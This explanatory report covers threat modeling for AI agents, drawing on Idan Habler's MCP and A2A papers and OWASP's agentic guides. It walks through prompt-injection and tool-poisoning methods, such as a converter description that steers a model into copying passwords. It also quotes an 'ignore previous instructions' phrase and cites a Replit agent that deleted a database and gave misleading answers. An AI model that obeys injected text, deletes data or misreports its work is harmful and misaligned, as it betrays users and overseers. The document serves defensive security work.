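# Idan Habler on threat modeling for agentic and multi-agent AI systems

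## Who is Idan Habler, and how do the OWASP guides describe threats to AI agents?

Idan Habler, a researcher at Cisco, the networking company, works on the security of AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans steps and carries them out with tools, such as a web browser, a database or an email account. In 2025 Habler and several coauthors published papers on the protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another, on deceptive tools, and on a naming service for agents. He also helps write guidance on agents for OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security advice for software developers.

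Habler holds a doctorate in software and information systems engineering from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, where he researched cyber risk assessment and advanced threats to complex systems. According to Cisco's *Idan Habler*, a staff biography, he held senior cyber research and security roles in Israel's military and worked at Intuit, the maker of accounting and tax software, before joining Cisco. OWASP AppSec Israel's *Idan Habler*, a speaker biography from 2025, lists him as a member of Intuit's adversarial AI team, A2RS, which looks for weaknesses in AI applications and develops ways to reduce them. By May 2026 he was at Cisco. The 2025 papers state that they are unrelated to the authors' jobs, so their proposals are the joint work of the named authors, not of either company.

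### Basic terms

A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that pass tasks and results to one another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, is a standard for connecting models to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced, is a protocol that lets agents find one another and delegate tasks.

Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. One sentence in an email can be enough, because the model receives the user's request and the email as a single stream of text. Threat modeling means listing, before deployment, what an attacker could target, who the attacker might be, how the attack would work and how to defend against it.

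Most of the defenses come from ordinary computer security. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing who issued a piece of data and that nobody has altered it since. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a named party. An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that permits stated actions, such as reading one calendar. Zero trust is the rule that a system checks every request, wherever it comes from. These measures establish who is making a request and what they may do, but not whether an authorized agent has just read an email with an instruction planted in it.

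### OWASP and its Agentic Security Initiative

OWASP became known for its Top 10 list of flaws in web applications. OWASP (2025) describes its GenAI Security Project as a global, open-source community that documents the security and safety risks of generative AI and ways to reduce them. The project's Agentic Security Initiative, co-led by John Sotiropoulos and Ron F. Del Rosario, deals with agents. Since February 2025, it has published a threat list, a threat modeling guide, development guidelines and code samples.

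Descriptions of Habler's role at OWASP vary slightly. The 2025 conference biography lists him as co-leading an initiative workstream on securing agentic applications, while Cisco calls him a core team member of OWASP's work on the same subject. OWASP's own documents list him as a core contributor.

### The threat list

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), in full *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, is the initiative's master list of threats. OWASP published the first edition on 17 February 2025 and version 1.1 in December. The contributor page names two co-leads and lists Habler, with his Intuit affiliation, as one of twelve core contributors. It does not show who worked on which chapter, so there is no basis for crediting him with any particular threat or defense.

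The guide begins with a reference architecture, a plan of a typical agent's parts. An application takes requests in natural language, sometimes with images or files, and passes them to one or more language models for reasoning. It then calls services, which may be built-in functions, local tools or remote ones. Either the software framework makes the call through a tool interface, or the model returns the code for the call and the agent runs it. The application also uses a store for long-term memory and other data sources, often a vector database, which represents documents as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the agent fetches the documents nearest to a question and adds them to the model's input. A multi-agent system repeats these parts and adds channels between the agents, and sometimes a coordinating agent.

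From this plan OWASP derives seventeen numbered threats and arranges them under six questions that a developer can ask about a system.

| Question about the system | Threats to consider if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does the agent work out its own steps? | T6 goal manipulation; T7 misaligned and deceptive behavior; T8 untraceable actions |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 memory poisoning; T5 cascading hallucinations |
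| Does it act through tools or outside services? | T2 tool misuse; T3 privilege compromise; T4 resource overload; T11 unexpected code execution; T16 abuse of inter-agent protocols; T17 supply chain compromise |
| Does it rely on authentication? | T9 identity spoofing |
| Does it need people to do its work? | T10 overwhelmed human reviewers; T15 manipulation of users |
| Do several agents interact? | T12 poisoned communication; T13 rogue agents; T14 human attacks on the group |

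Goal manipulation (T6) is prompt injection that alters an agent's plans. In one of OWASP's examples, a user asks an office assistant to summarize recent email. One message contains new instructions, and the assistant chains its tools together to send data out instead. In a slower version, the attacker plants small sub-goals one at a time, so that each step looks reasonable while the agent drifts from its task. Among other defenses, OWASP proposes having another model check the agent and flag large deviations from its goal. This may well catch crude attacks, but the checking model is also a language model and is vulnerable to the same attack if it reads the attacker's text.

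In memory poisoning (T1), an attacker gets false information into an agent's memory, and the agent acts on it later. In OWASP's example, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until it records charter flights as free and books them without checking payment. If several users share one memory, an attack by one affects the rest. OWASP recommends scanning content before storing it, recording its source, keeping users' sessions apart, limiting how long entries last, and taking snapshots so that operators can roll back to a clean state.

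In tool misuse (T2), an attacker tricks an agent into misusing tools it already has permission to use, so no stolen password is needed. The attacker might trick a booking agent into reserving 500 seats instead of one, or get a customer service agent to extract valuable customer records and mail them out. Because the agent has permission for each call, checking calls one at a time will pass the whole sequence. OWASP therefore adds rate limits, logs of every tool call and detection of suspicious chains.

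Privilege compromise (T3) covers weak or badly configured permissions, and the guide connects it with an old problem in computer security, the confused deputy. The agent has more authority than the person talking to it, and that person gets it to use the extra authority on their behalf. For example, if an agent can run any query on a company database and does not check the requester's own rights, a junior employee or an outsider can use it to read records they could not open directly. The remedy is to give the agent only the rights its task needs and to check whether the person behind each request has the right to make it.

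For multi-agent systems, OWASP separates poisoned communication (T12) from rogue agents (T13), a distinction that matters for cryptographic defenses. Signing messages exposes a forger who has no valid key, but it does not stop an agent that an attacker has taken over, because that agent signs its harmful messages with its real key. In one scenario, a compromised agent in a financial system passes malicious logic along in its output, and other agents take it in and repeat it. OWASP acknowledges that cryptographic attestation for language models (proof that the model in use is the expected, unmodified one) does not exist yet, so it recommends controlled hosting, regular attack exercises and monitoring instead.

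Each of the six questions has a mitigation playbook, divided into prevention, response and monitoring. The playbook on tools has the most specific instructions: run each tool in an isolated environment, destroy that environment after use, grant access only for the moment when the agent needs it, and digitally sign tool definitions and agent descriptions. Habler and coauthors later developed a detailed version of this signing for MCP. The advice in other playbooks is vaguer. The memory playbook, for example, calls for "probabilistic truth-checking" of new knowledge but gives no procedure for it. The multi-agent playbook requires several agents to agree before a high-risk action, which helps only if their errors are independent, and agents that run on one model and read the same poisoned document are likely to make the same error.

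The guide is a useful catalog, but it doesn't measure how often any of these defenses succeeds. Version 1.1 also has some inconsistencies. The introduction to the playbooks gives their number as five, but there are six. OWASP also explains why it has not added a separate threat for supply chains, then adds one as T17 a few pages later.

### STRIDE, MAESTRO and the multi-agent guide

OWASP kept the threat list free of any formal method, partly because methods can put newcomers off. But its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0*, published on 23 April 2025, applies the list to systems of several agents and uses a method called MAESTRO.

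STRIDE is an older threat modeling checklist from Microsoft. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Ken Huang, a core contributor to the OWASP list who has also written with Habler, introduced another method, MAESTRO, in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025). He accepts STRIDE as a starting point but argues that it omits attacks on machine learning, such as corrupted training data, and doesn't work well for systems whose behavior nobody can fully predict. He adds that it doesn't explicitly consider what happens when several agents interact, and he finds similar gaps in five other methods.

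Part of this case is weaker than it looks, because several of the numbered threats fit easily under STRIDE. Elevate's *Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling*, a consultancy's summary of the guide, classifies impersonating an agent as spoofing and poisoning its memory as tampering. The clearer gap in STRIDE is harm that begins without an attacker. A model that invents a company rule has not spoofed or tampered with anything, but the invented rule can still cost money.

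MAESTRO replaces the checklist of attacks with a tour of the system in seven layers:

1. Foundation models: the language models that do the reasoning.
2. Data operations: databases, document stores and retrieval.
3. Agent frameworks: the software that manages workflows and tool calls.
4. Deployment and infrastructure: servers, networks and the accounts under which agents run.
5. Evaluation and observability: testing, logging and monitoring.
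6. Security and compliance: access rules and legal requirements, which cut across all the other layers.
7. Agent ecosystem: the agents, users and business applications that the system deals with.

The analyst lists threats for each layer, then looks for chains of threats that cross layers. In one of the guide's worked examples, an agent reads an employee's expense claim and receipt, looks up company policy in a vector database, and approves or rejects the claim. *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios*, an online adaptation of the OWASP guide, traces one failure through the system, with figures.

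In layer 1, the model generates a false rule that expenses under $1,000 need no receipt, when the real policy requires receipts above $25. In layer 2, the agent's working notes feed back into its retrieval system, which stores the false rule without marking it as the model's output. The next time the agent looks up the receipt policy, it retrieves the rule as company policy. In layer 3, an employee submits a $950 claim with no receipt, and the agent approves it and triggers payment, using the right tool correctly. Human reviewers see only a sample of decisions, so the payment may go out before anyone notices.

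For the remaining layers of the same example, *Case Studies*, from the same adaptation, includes account credentials left in a code repository (layer 4), an attacker who deletes selected log entries (layer 5), and a policy engine that applies the wrong approval limits (layer 6). In layer 7, where people interact with the system, Elevate describes an attacker who floods the reviewers with requests until fraudulent claims get through.

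*Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios* concludes that no analysis of a single layer would have found the whole chain from invented rule to payment. That seems too strong. A reviewer of layer 2 who asked what writes to the policy database would have found that the model does, and OWASP's earlier guide already listed cascading hallucinations as threat T5 and source records for memory as a defense. If the database accepted only documents that the finance department had approved, the chain would break there. The layers do give reviewers a way to search for such chains, by prompting them to ask where each layer's output goes next. They also expose a tension in OWASP's advice. The playbook on human reviewers recommends automating low-risk approvals to spare people from fatigue, but automatic approval is what allows the invented rule to lead to a payment.

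The other worked examples are ElizaOS, a system whose agents trade on blockchains, and MCP. *Case Studies* presents all of them as plausible scenarios, not real incidents. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) found further failures that the taxonomy doesn't cover, including reasoning that collapses as it passes from a planning agent to an executing one, and agents that begin to coordinate covertly.

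Habler's part in this guide is doubtful. His 2025 papers cite it under the names of Huang, Sheriff, Sotiropoulos, Del Rosario and Lu, but not his. He did use the guide's method, MAESTRO, in April 2025, when he and Huang applied it to A2A in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*.

The two guides use the number T16 for different threats. The multi-agent guide added its own threats to the original fifteen, starting with T16, a model that treats identical claims differently. In version 1.1 of the threat list, T16 is the abuse of protocols such as MCP and A2A.

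### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

On 9 December 2025 the initiative released a shorter list for people who need to know where to start. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten entries: goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. The initiative also released version 1.1 of the longer list alongside it, a minor update to keep the two consistent.

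Most of the content carries over from the earlier guide. Identity spoofing and privilege compromise now share one entry, and the entry on cascading hallucinations now covers cascading failures from any cause. Resource overload and untraceable actions no longer have their own entries. The larger change is that most entries now come with a named incident or demonstrated exploit, while the earlier guide relied largely on invented scenarios.

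The example for goal hijack is EchoLeak, in which an email with a hidden instruction caused Microsoft's Copilot assistant to leak data without the victim clicking on anything. Sotiropoulos (2026), in the slides *Agentic Security*, points out that Copilot acted with the victim's own permissions. He concludes that zero trust still matters but "alone is not enough", and he adds content checks, tighter limits on what agents may do, and monitoring. EchoLeak shows the limits of signatures, certificates and tokens, which Habler and coauthors use for much of their 2025 work.

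The categories are also loose enough that the two documents classify the same incidents differently. In July 2025 an attacker inserted a destructive prompt into the code of Amazon Q, a programming assistant, and Amazon unknowingly shipped it to users, though the prompt failed to run as intended. The longer list files this under supply chain compromise, while the Top 10 uses it as an example of tool misuse. In another incident, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database and gave misleading answers about it. The longer list files this under supply chain compromise too, but the Top 10 files it under rogue agents. Both classifications of Amazon Q are defensible, since an attack can enter through one weakness and do its damage through another. But anyone who counts incidents by category to decide where to spend money will get different answers from the two documents,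 even though OWASP released them together.

Sotiropoulos's slides list Habler as one of nine members of the initiative's core team. The Top 10 has its own leaders, with Sotiropoulos as chair and Keren Katz as co-lead, and neither the slides nor the launch post lists a separate role for Habler in it.

### Memory attacks in Habler's Cisco research

Two 2026 posts on Habler's Cisco author page can be used to check the taxonomy against later findings. In the first, Cisco researchers found a way to compromise the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that affected every project and session and persisted after a reboot. According to the post's title, the researchers both identified and remediated the problem.

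The Claude Code compromise is plainly memory poisoning, which is T1 in OWASP's long list and the sixth entry in its Top 10. OWASP had defined the category before the compromise was discovered, and Sotiropoulos's slides describe a comparable attack on Google's Gemini, which was still following attacker-influenced behavior weeks later. One of OWASP's main defenses against T1 is to keep sessions separate, but the Claude Code compromise crossed that boundary. Restarting the program does not help either if the harmful entry survives in storage. Source records and rollback look like the most relevant of OWASP's measures, because someone has to find the entry and remove it. The category covers memory risks in general, so developers could not have learned from it that one poisoned entry in Claude Code would reach every project on the machine.

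The other post covers adversarial hubness in RAG systems. Hubs are items in a vector database that lie close to an unusually large number of others. An attacker can craft a document to act as a hub, so that it turns up in answers to many unrelated questions. This degrades the retrieval step for as long as the document stays in the database.

OWASP's coverage is patchier here. *Agentic AI* mentions poisoned vector databases in a scenario under tool misuse but leaves RAG security mostly to OWASP's separate list for language model applications. The multi-agent guide has an entry for RAG manipulation (T18), but its examples concern crafted queries and expense claims rather than a planted document that attracts other users' queries. The Top 10 comes closest, since Sotiropoulos's explanation of memory poisoning explicitly includes RAG stores. Scanning each document's text before storing it could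 still miss a hub, because the text may look harmless by itself. A defender would have to monitor retrieval across many queries for documents that often come back for unrelated questions.

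## What attacks did Habler and coauthors identify in MCP and A2A, and would their defenses work?

In April 2025 Habler and coauthors published threat models of MCP and A2A. Both papers sort threats with MAESTRO and recommend many defenses. Most of the measures against forged identities and altered messages would work. Harmful text that a model reads is harder to defend against in both protocols, because it can come from a correctly identified sender in a correctly signed message.

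### How MCP works

An MCP system has three parts. The host is the AI application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the programming tool Cursor. A client runs inside the host and handles the connection to a server. The server is a program that gives access to something outside the model, such as a calendar or a company database. One host can connect to many servers at once.

A server can offer tools, which carry out actions, resources, which supply data, and prompts, which are reusable templates for common requests. Each tool has a definition that gives its name, a description in ordinary language and the format of its input. The host puts these definitions into the model's input together with the user's request. To use a tool, the model writes a call. The host checks the call against its policy or asks the user to approve it, and the client passes it to the server. The result then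 goes into the model's input.

*Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security by Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), describes this approval step as the main defense and often the only one. Much software now depends on this step. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of MCP development kits at more than 400 million a month.

### The MCP threat model

*Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Narajala and Habler, 2025) identifies 21 threats and groups them by the part of the system they affect.

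| Component | Threats |
|---|---|
| Server | Unauthorized access; exploitation of vulnerable functions; denial of service; interception of traffic; interference between clients; data leaks; poor audit logs; fake servers |
| Client | Impersonation; insecure communication; mismatched data formats; unpredictable requests from the model |
| Host | Model errors and exploits; compromise of the host machine |
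| Data sources | Weak access control; altered or drifting data; data theft |
| Tools | Misuse; resource exhaustion; tool poisoning |
| Prompts | Prompt injection |

On the server side, they recommend a separate network segment for MCP servers, so an attacker who breaks into one cannot easily reach the rest of the company's network. A gateway in front of the servers rejects malformed messages, limits request rates and looks for suspicious patterns. Containers restrict what each server process can do. Access tokens should be short-lived, valid for a single server or tool, and tied to the client that received them, so a stolen copy is useless. New tools go through a security review before anyone connects them.

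The client side follows a zero-trust approach. The system grants access only for the length of a task and requires a stronger login when behavior looks unusual. Clients verify tools' signatures and reject messages with unexpected fields. Filters search the servers' responses for personal data and secrets.

This is sound advice for almost any sensitive web service, and many of the 21 threats are ordinary web threats. But it is puzzling that Narajala and Habler recommend containers "only when a code execution environment is not present", because isolation matters most when code is executed, and elsewhere they recommend running tools in sandboxes.

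Habler and coauthors offer three ways to deploy these defenses. A dedicated security zone gives the strongest isolation and suits banks and hospitals, but it adds work and can cut MCP off from the company's other systems. Putting MCP behind an existing API gateway is quicker and keeps one set of rules for all services, but security then depends on how well the gateway handles MCP. Running the components as containers on a platform such as Kubernetes scales well but requires staff who can configure it correctly. The paper gives no figures for these drawbacks.

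Habler and coauthors also did not attack a system protected by any of these defenses. They acknowledge that their validation is "primarily conceptual and scenario-based", and that there is little public data on real MCP attacks or on how well particular countermeasures work.

### Tool poisoning

In tool poisoning, an attacker manipulates a tool's description or parameters so that the model misbehaves. For example, a currency converter's description could include an instruction to first read the user's saved passwords and put them in a field called "notes". The host loads this description with those of the other tools. When the user asks for a conversion, the model calls a file-reading tool from a different server, copies the passwords into "notes" and calls the converter, without either tool malfunctioning.

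Narajala and Habler propose several checks on descriptions, and this example gets past most of them:

- Validation against a fixed format passes, because the description is supposed to be text. Removing script tags changes nothing, because the instruction contains none.
- Pattern matching can catch a known phrase such as "ignore previous instructions", but the attacker can reword it.
- Comparing a tool's permissions with its stated purpose would expose a converter that asks to read files. This converter doesn't ask, because it gets the model to use another tool's access.
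- A signature is no obstacle if the attacker wrote the description, because the attacker can sign it.

Semantic analysis, in which software examines what the description means, has a better chance. The authors mention it only briefly and do not say how to do it.

They also propose running tools in a sandbox and comparing their behavior with a normal baseline. If the converter runs on the company's own machines, a sandbox that blocks outgoing connections would keep the passwords inside, but if it is a remote service, the call itself sends them out. The proposed filter checks server responses, whereas this attack puts the passwords in the call, although the gateway rules do cover call parameters. Behavior monitoring could detect that a password file went to a currency converter, but only if it covers both tools, and perhaps only after the first theft.

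Krakauer and Schaad (2026) are more pessimistic in *Where Does MCP Security End?*. They assessed whether a server's developer can fix each of the ten MCP risks on OWASP's list, and how reliably. They rated seven as high or medium confidence and three as low. Tool poisoning was rated low because MCP delivers data and instructions to the model in one stream of language. They also observed a real company's file-transfer server, where a team tried to mark untrusted content by wrapping it in tags. This failed because the MCP specification has no way to carry or recognize such tags.

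That evidence comes from one server, and one of the researchers took part in the work they were observing. The study also leaves out defenses in the host, where a company can still require approval or block a combination of tools. But it supports the narrower point that a server developer cannot make a model treat text only as data.

The MCP project takes a similar view of its own tool annotations, labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Its March post states that an untrusted server can lie in these labels and that they do not help a model resist prompt injection (Model Context Protocol, 2026). For firm guarantees, the post points to sandboxing and network controls, which Narajala and Habler had also recommended. It adds that a tool's risk depends on what else is in the session, which a table of threats sorted by component can easily miss, as the converter shows.

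### How an A2A exchange works

*Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes A2A as it stood at launch. In A2A, a client agent assigns work to a remote agent.

1. The client agent fetches the remote agent's Agent Card from a standard web address. The card is a public file that gives the agent's name, provider, skills, address and login requirements.
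2. The client agent logs in by a method named on the card and sends a task with a unique number.
3. The remote agent works on the task. It either replies when finished or streams updates over an open connection.
4. If it needs more information, it marks the task "input required", and the client agent replies under the same task number.
5. The task ends as completed, failed or canceled. The result, called an artifact, can be text, a file or structured data.

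The remote agent does not reveal its reasoning or tools, so the client agent chooses a partner based largely on the card.

### Forgery, replay and escalation in A2A

The A2A paper lists ten threats. In Agent Card spoofing, an attacker publishes a forged card on a domain that looks like a trusted one, such as one with a misspelled company name. A client agent that accepts the card sends its tasks, and any confidential data in them, to the attacker.

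Habler and colleagues recommend signed cards, encrypted connections with certificate checks, a trusted registry and reputation scores. An encrypted connection alone won't stop this attack, because the attacker can get a valid certificate for the misspelled domain. A signature stops the forgery if the client agent already knows which key the real company uses. If the agent takes the key from the card itself, the attacker can sign with their own key. At first contact, the agent therefore needs to learn which key to expect from an outside source, such as a directory.

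In a task replay attack, an attacker captures a valid request and sends it again, so that a remote agent books or pays twice. The main defense is a nonce, a number that a sender uses only once. The remote agent stores the nonces it has received and rejects repeats. A timestamp limits how long it must store them, and a message authentication code, a checksum that requires a secret key, prevents an attacker from swapping in a new nonce. The task number alone cannot identify repeats, because legitimate follow-up messages reuse it. Habler and coauthors also suggest designing tasks so that a repeat has no further effect. Together these measures should stop replay, but like signatures, they do not stop an agent that an attacker has taken over.

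In cross-agent task escalation, a malicious agent collects Agent Cards to learn what each agent offers, then submits tasks with forged credentials to reach data it has no right to. Checking the credentials on every task defeats the forgery, and narrow permissions limit the damage if a credential is stolen. Longer chains of agents are harder to protect. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) analyzed version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification and found that each agent learns only the identity of its immediate caller. Suppose agent A passes a user's task to agent B, which the attacker controls, and B passes it to agent C. C asks for a login to an outside service, and the request travels back to the user, where it appears to come from A. The user supplies the credential, and B can copy it as it passes through to C. Checking credentials at each step does not reveal the theft because none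 of them are forged.

The threats besides poisoned cards are malformed messages, impersonated servers, altered artifacts, insiders who switch off logging, compromised software dependencies, and stolen or badly checked tokens. The paper recommends familiar defenses against these, such as strict format checks, mutual certificate checks, signed artifacts, and protected logs.

Habler and coauthors apply the list to two case studies. In the first, agents from several vendors edit documents together. In the second, agents in different departments analyze sensitive data and combine their results. They rate the likelihood of attack as high in the first and medium to high in the second, based on how open and complex the systems are. For the data analysis, they recommend differential privacy, federated learning and secure multi-party computation, which mainly keep the data confidential. But they also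 name poisoned data as a key threat in that case, and a department could still contribute false results with all three defenses in place.

### Poisoned Agent Cards

A poisoned card contains instructions for the model that reads it. The attacker can hide them in a skill's name, description, tags or examples. The agent that reads the card may then drop its goal or reveal data before it sends the remote agent a task.

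Habler and colleagues recommend cleaning the card's text, allowing only listed characters, escaping special characters, checking the format and enforcing a Content Security Policy. A Content Security Policy controls which scripts a web page may run in a browser, so it doesn't affect how a language model responds to text. Allowing only listed characters blocks invisible or look-alike letters that hide an instruction from a human reviewer, but it doesn't block an instruction in plain English.

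Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, checked 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid Agent Cards. One of them, for a cryptocurrency agent, illustrates the problem. It stated that for certain requests "Einstein should be the top recommendation". The sentence uses ordinary letters and fits the format, and a genuine signature from the company would not change its effect.

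Two annotators judged the 310 cards by their text alone and, after discussion, labeled this one malicious, 27 suspicious and 282 benign. So deliberate manipulation was rare among public cards, though the population is small and the labels do not show how the agents behave.

The same researchers tested whether language models can spot bad cards. They altered each of 60 benign cards in ten ways, one for each type of attack. The best of nine models, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. Mistral Nemo, a small open model, caught 33.7%. On the real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 that the annotators distrusted, but also flagged 14 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 45.7% of the harmless cards, which would be too many for a useful filter.

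The best model's results suggest that Krakauer and Schaad go too far, at least for cards, when they write that a poisoned description cannot be statistically distinguished from legitimate instructions. The results also suggest that the semantic analysis in the MCP paper was a better idea than the character rules in the A2A paper. But nobody in this test rewrote the cards repeatedly until they fooled the model, as a determined attacker would. The checker also read only the first six kilobytes of each card's selected text, so it would miss any instruction placed after that point. And the study measured only detection, not how often an agent would have obeyed a card that got through.

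### Attacks that cross from one protocol to the other

The A2A paper uses an insurance claim to show how the two protocols work together. A claim agent looks up a customer's policy in a database over MCP. The customer needs a replacement car, so the claim agent fetches a rental-car agent's card, logs in and delegates the booking over A2A. The rental-car agent searches the available vehicles and processes the rental agreement over MCP, then returns the result.

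Habler and colleagues warn that a weakness in the A2A login could give an attacker access to MCP tools, but they do not trace such an attack. In one possible version, the rental-car agent accepts access tokens without checking their signatures, a mistake the paper lists among its identity threats. An attacker forges a token in the claim agent's name and uses it to order a car. The rental-car agent then calls its booking tool with its own valid MCP credentials, and the MCP server accepts the call because it comes from a known agent with permission to make it. The attacker gets the car without holding an MCP credential. Checking the A2A token's signature would stop this attack.

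In the other direction, the authors mention that a badly protected MCP connection could leak information useful for an attack over A2A, such as a token. An attacker could also succeed without a leak by planting text that an agent reads over MCP. For example, the attacker could edit the notes on a vehicle record to say that the rental company must send the customer's full policy file to a "verification" address before it releases the car. The rental-car agent would read the note over MCP, mark its task "input required" and ask the claim agent for the file. The claim agent would fetch the file from the policy database and send it over A2A, and the rental-car agent would forward it to the attacker.

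Every token and signature in this exchange is valid. A fixed rule in the claim agent would work better. Under that rule, the agent would give rental companies only the dates, the type of car and the coverage limit, whatever reason they gave for wanting more. This applies the principle of least privilege, which both papers recommend, to the data that crosses the boundary.

### Which attacks have researchers demonstrated?

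When the two papers appeared, there was little to test their defenses against. Three months later, *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025), which Huang co-wrote, still described multi-agent systems as lacking quantitative security benchmarks.

Researchers have since shown that several of the threats are practical. For MCP, Lotfi and colleagues credit Radosevich and Halloran with demonstrating tool poisoning and data theft across servers. The MCP project's March 2026 post describes an attack that began with a malicious description in a Google Calendar event. The model read the description through an MCP calendar server, and the attacker could then steal data through a tool that ran code on the user's machine.

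For A2A, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues report that Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar used manipulated cards in a testbed to redirect agents to addresses an attacker controlled. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also describe A2ASecBench, a 2026 benchmark with six classes of attack, including card spoofing and false claims about an agent's abilities. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) reports that another benchmark, AIP-Bench, demonstrated a chain of steps that hijacked a payment on commercial agent platforms.

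Defenses have received less attention than attacks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, found 44 works devoted mainly to evaluation. Forty-two of them test an attack or a failure, and only 16 of those also test a defense. Lotfi and colleagues list attacks that pass between A2A and MCP, like those in the insurance example, as future work.

### What the current specifications contain

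MCP has adopted much of the advice on access tokens. Its draft authorization rules from before the July 2026 release require servers to check that a token was issued for them and forbid servers from passing a client's token on to another service. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the list of changes in that release, adds that clients must not reuse credentials with a different authorization server and must check the issuer's name when a login response includes it. The list includes neither signed tool definitions nor tokens tied to one client.

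The release also removes sessions from the protocol. Narajala and Habler had asked for strict separation between sessions, and Akamai, a security vendor, says the change ends session hijacking at the protocol level. But a server that stores data between requests now issues a reference to that data, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. The server's developer has to make sure that one customer cannot use another's reference.

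A2A has adopted card signatures but made them optional. AG2's *Card Signing*, a documentation page for that agent-building framework, explains that signing a card and verifying one are separate settings, both off by default. Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* reports that the new version also lets a card declare that it requires mutual certificate checks. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that even login remains optional in the specification.

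Enabling every optional safeguard in A2A would not be enough. Lotfi and colleagues assumed that every party does so and follows the protocol's rules, and they still found eleven weaknesses. They used language models to turn the specification into a formal map of states and transitions, then searched it for attacks. The search produced 15 distinct candidates, of which human reviewers rejected four. One of the remaining weaknesses is the loss of identity along a chain of agents. Another is that nothing verifies the skills listed on an agent's card, so an agent can advertise expertise in medical records, receive a patient's file and return an invented answer without breaking any rule.

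A third weakness is missing from the 2025 list of ten. A2A lets an agent share a history across several tasks under a context number but does not record who owns that history. Any logged-in client that learns the number can start a task in another client's conversation, get answers based on its history and add false information for later. Lotfi and colleagues propose tying each context to the client that created it. They reported this flaw and the loss of identity to the A2A maintainers, who are working with them on changes to the specification.

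## How can an agent tell that a tool is genuine and unchanged?

Two 2025 papers that Habler coauthored deal with tools that are not what they appear to be. The first, from April, proposes a registry in which a company lists the tools its agents may use. The second, from June, proposes the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), an extension to MCP in which providers sign their tool definitions and the client checks them. Both proposals make it much harder to impersonate a known tool, but neither can show that a remote tool still runs the code it ran when somebody approved it.

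### Tool squatting

*Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler, 2025) defines tool squatting as "the deceptive registration or representation of a tool, capability, or resource" meant to mislead agents or exploit how they find tools. The name comes from domain squatting, in which someone registers a web address that resembles a well-known one.

In the first scenario, an insider gains access to a company's MCP server and edits the description of its "Data Aggregator" tool, which collects sales figures. The edit adds a claim that the tool sends a copy to an outside backup service, which the attacker controls. An agent that reads this takes the backup for a normal feature and may send the figures there itself, so the attacker doesn't have to change the tool's code.

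In the second scenario, a rogue administrator registers a malicious MCP server called SecureCodeAnalyzerV2. In its entry, the administrator advertises advanced vulnerability scanning with automatic fixes and requests full access to all code repositories. The administrator then changes the access policy to let every code-scanning agent use it. The agents send the company's code to the server, which inserts backdoors.

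The Data Aggregator attack is also tool poisoning in the usual sense, because the harm comes from a manipulated description. But the ETDI paper uses "tool poisoning" to mean impersonating a trusted tool, which is squatting. In its example, an attacker copies the name, description and input format of "SecureDocs Scanner", a tool from the fictional company TrustedSoft, and steals every document that users scan with the copy. The difference matters for any claim to prevent tool poisoning, because a signature exposes the copied scanner but doesn't stop a harmful description that the tool's real provider wrote and signed.

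### How the registry works

The proposed registry has five services:

- The tool registry stores each approved tool's description, address, version, software components and trust score.
- The agent registry stores each approved agent's identity, its roles and the tools it may use.
- The access control service decides whether a given agent may use a given tool under the current conditions.
- The credential service issues and revokes the credentials with which agents call tools.
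- The monitoring service logs registrations, searches, requests and changes in trust scores.

Only administrators can add tools or agents. An agent has to log in before it can search the registry, and it sees only the tools that the policies might allow it to use.

The paper's example tool is a text summarizer with a trust score of 92 out of 100. Its policy admits agents with the role of analyst and one agent by name. It also sets permitted hours, a limit of 1,000 requests a day and a minimum trust score. A request goes through these steps:

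1. The agent presents a signed token that contains its ID and asks to run the summarizer.
2. The registry checks the token, looks up the agent and confirms that the summarizer is on its list of allowed tools.
3. The access control service applies the policy, including the check that 92 meets the minimum.
4. The credential service issues a short-lived credential for this tool and action. Narajala and colleagues call this just-in-time provisioning, because the agent holds no credential until it needs one.
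5. The agent calls the summarizer directly, using the credential.
6. The credential expires, unless the registry revokes it sooner. The monitoring service logs every step.

The example shows a difficulty with short-lived credentials. The summarizer uses an API key, a fixed password for software, and the paper's design lets the credential service fetch such a key from a secure store. An ordinary key keeps working until the summarizer's provider cancels it, even if the agent was supposed to have it only briefly. Just-in-time provisioning therefore needs tools that accept temporary credentials, and the paper acknowledges that some tools may not.

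### Would the registry stop the two attacks?

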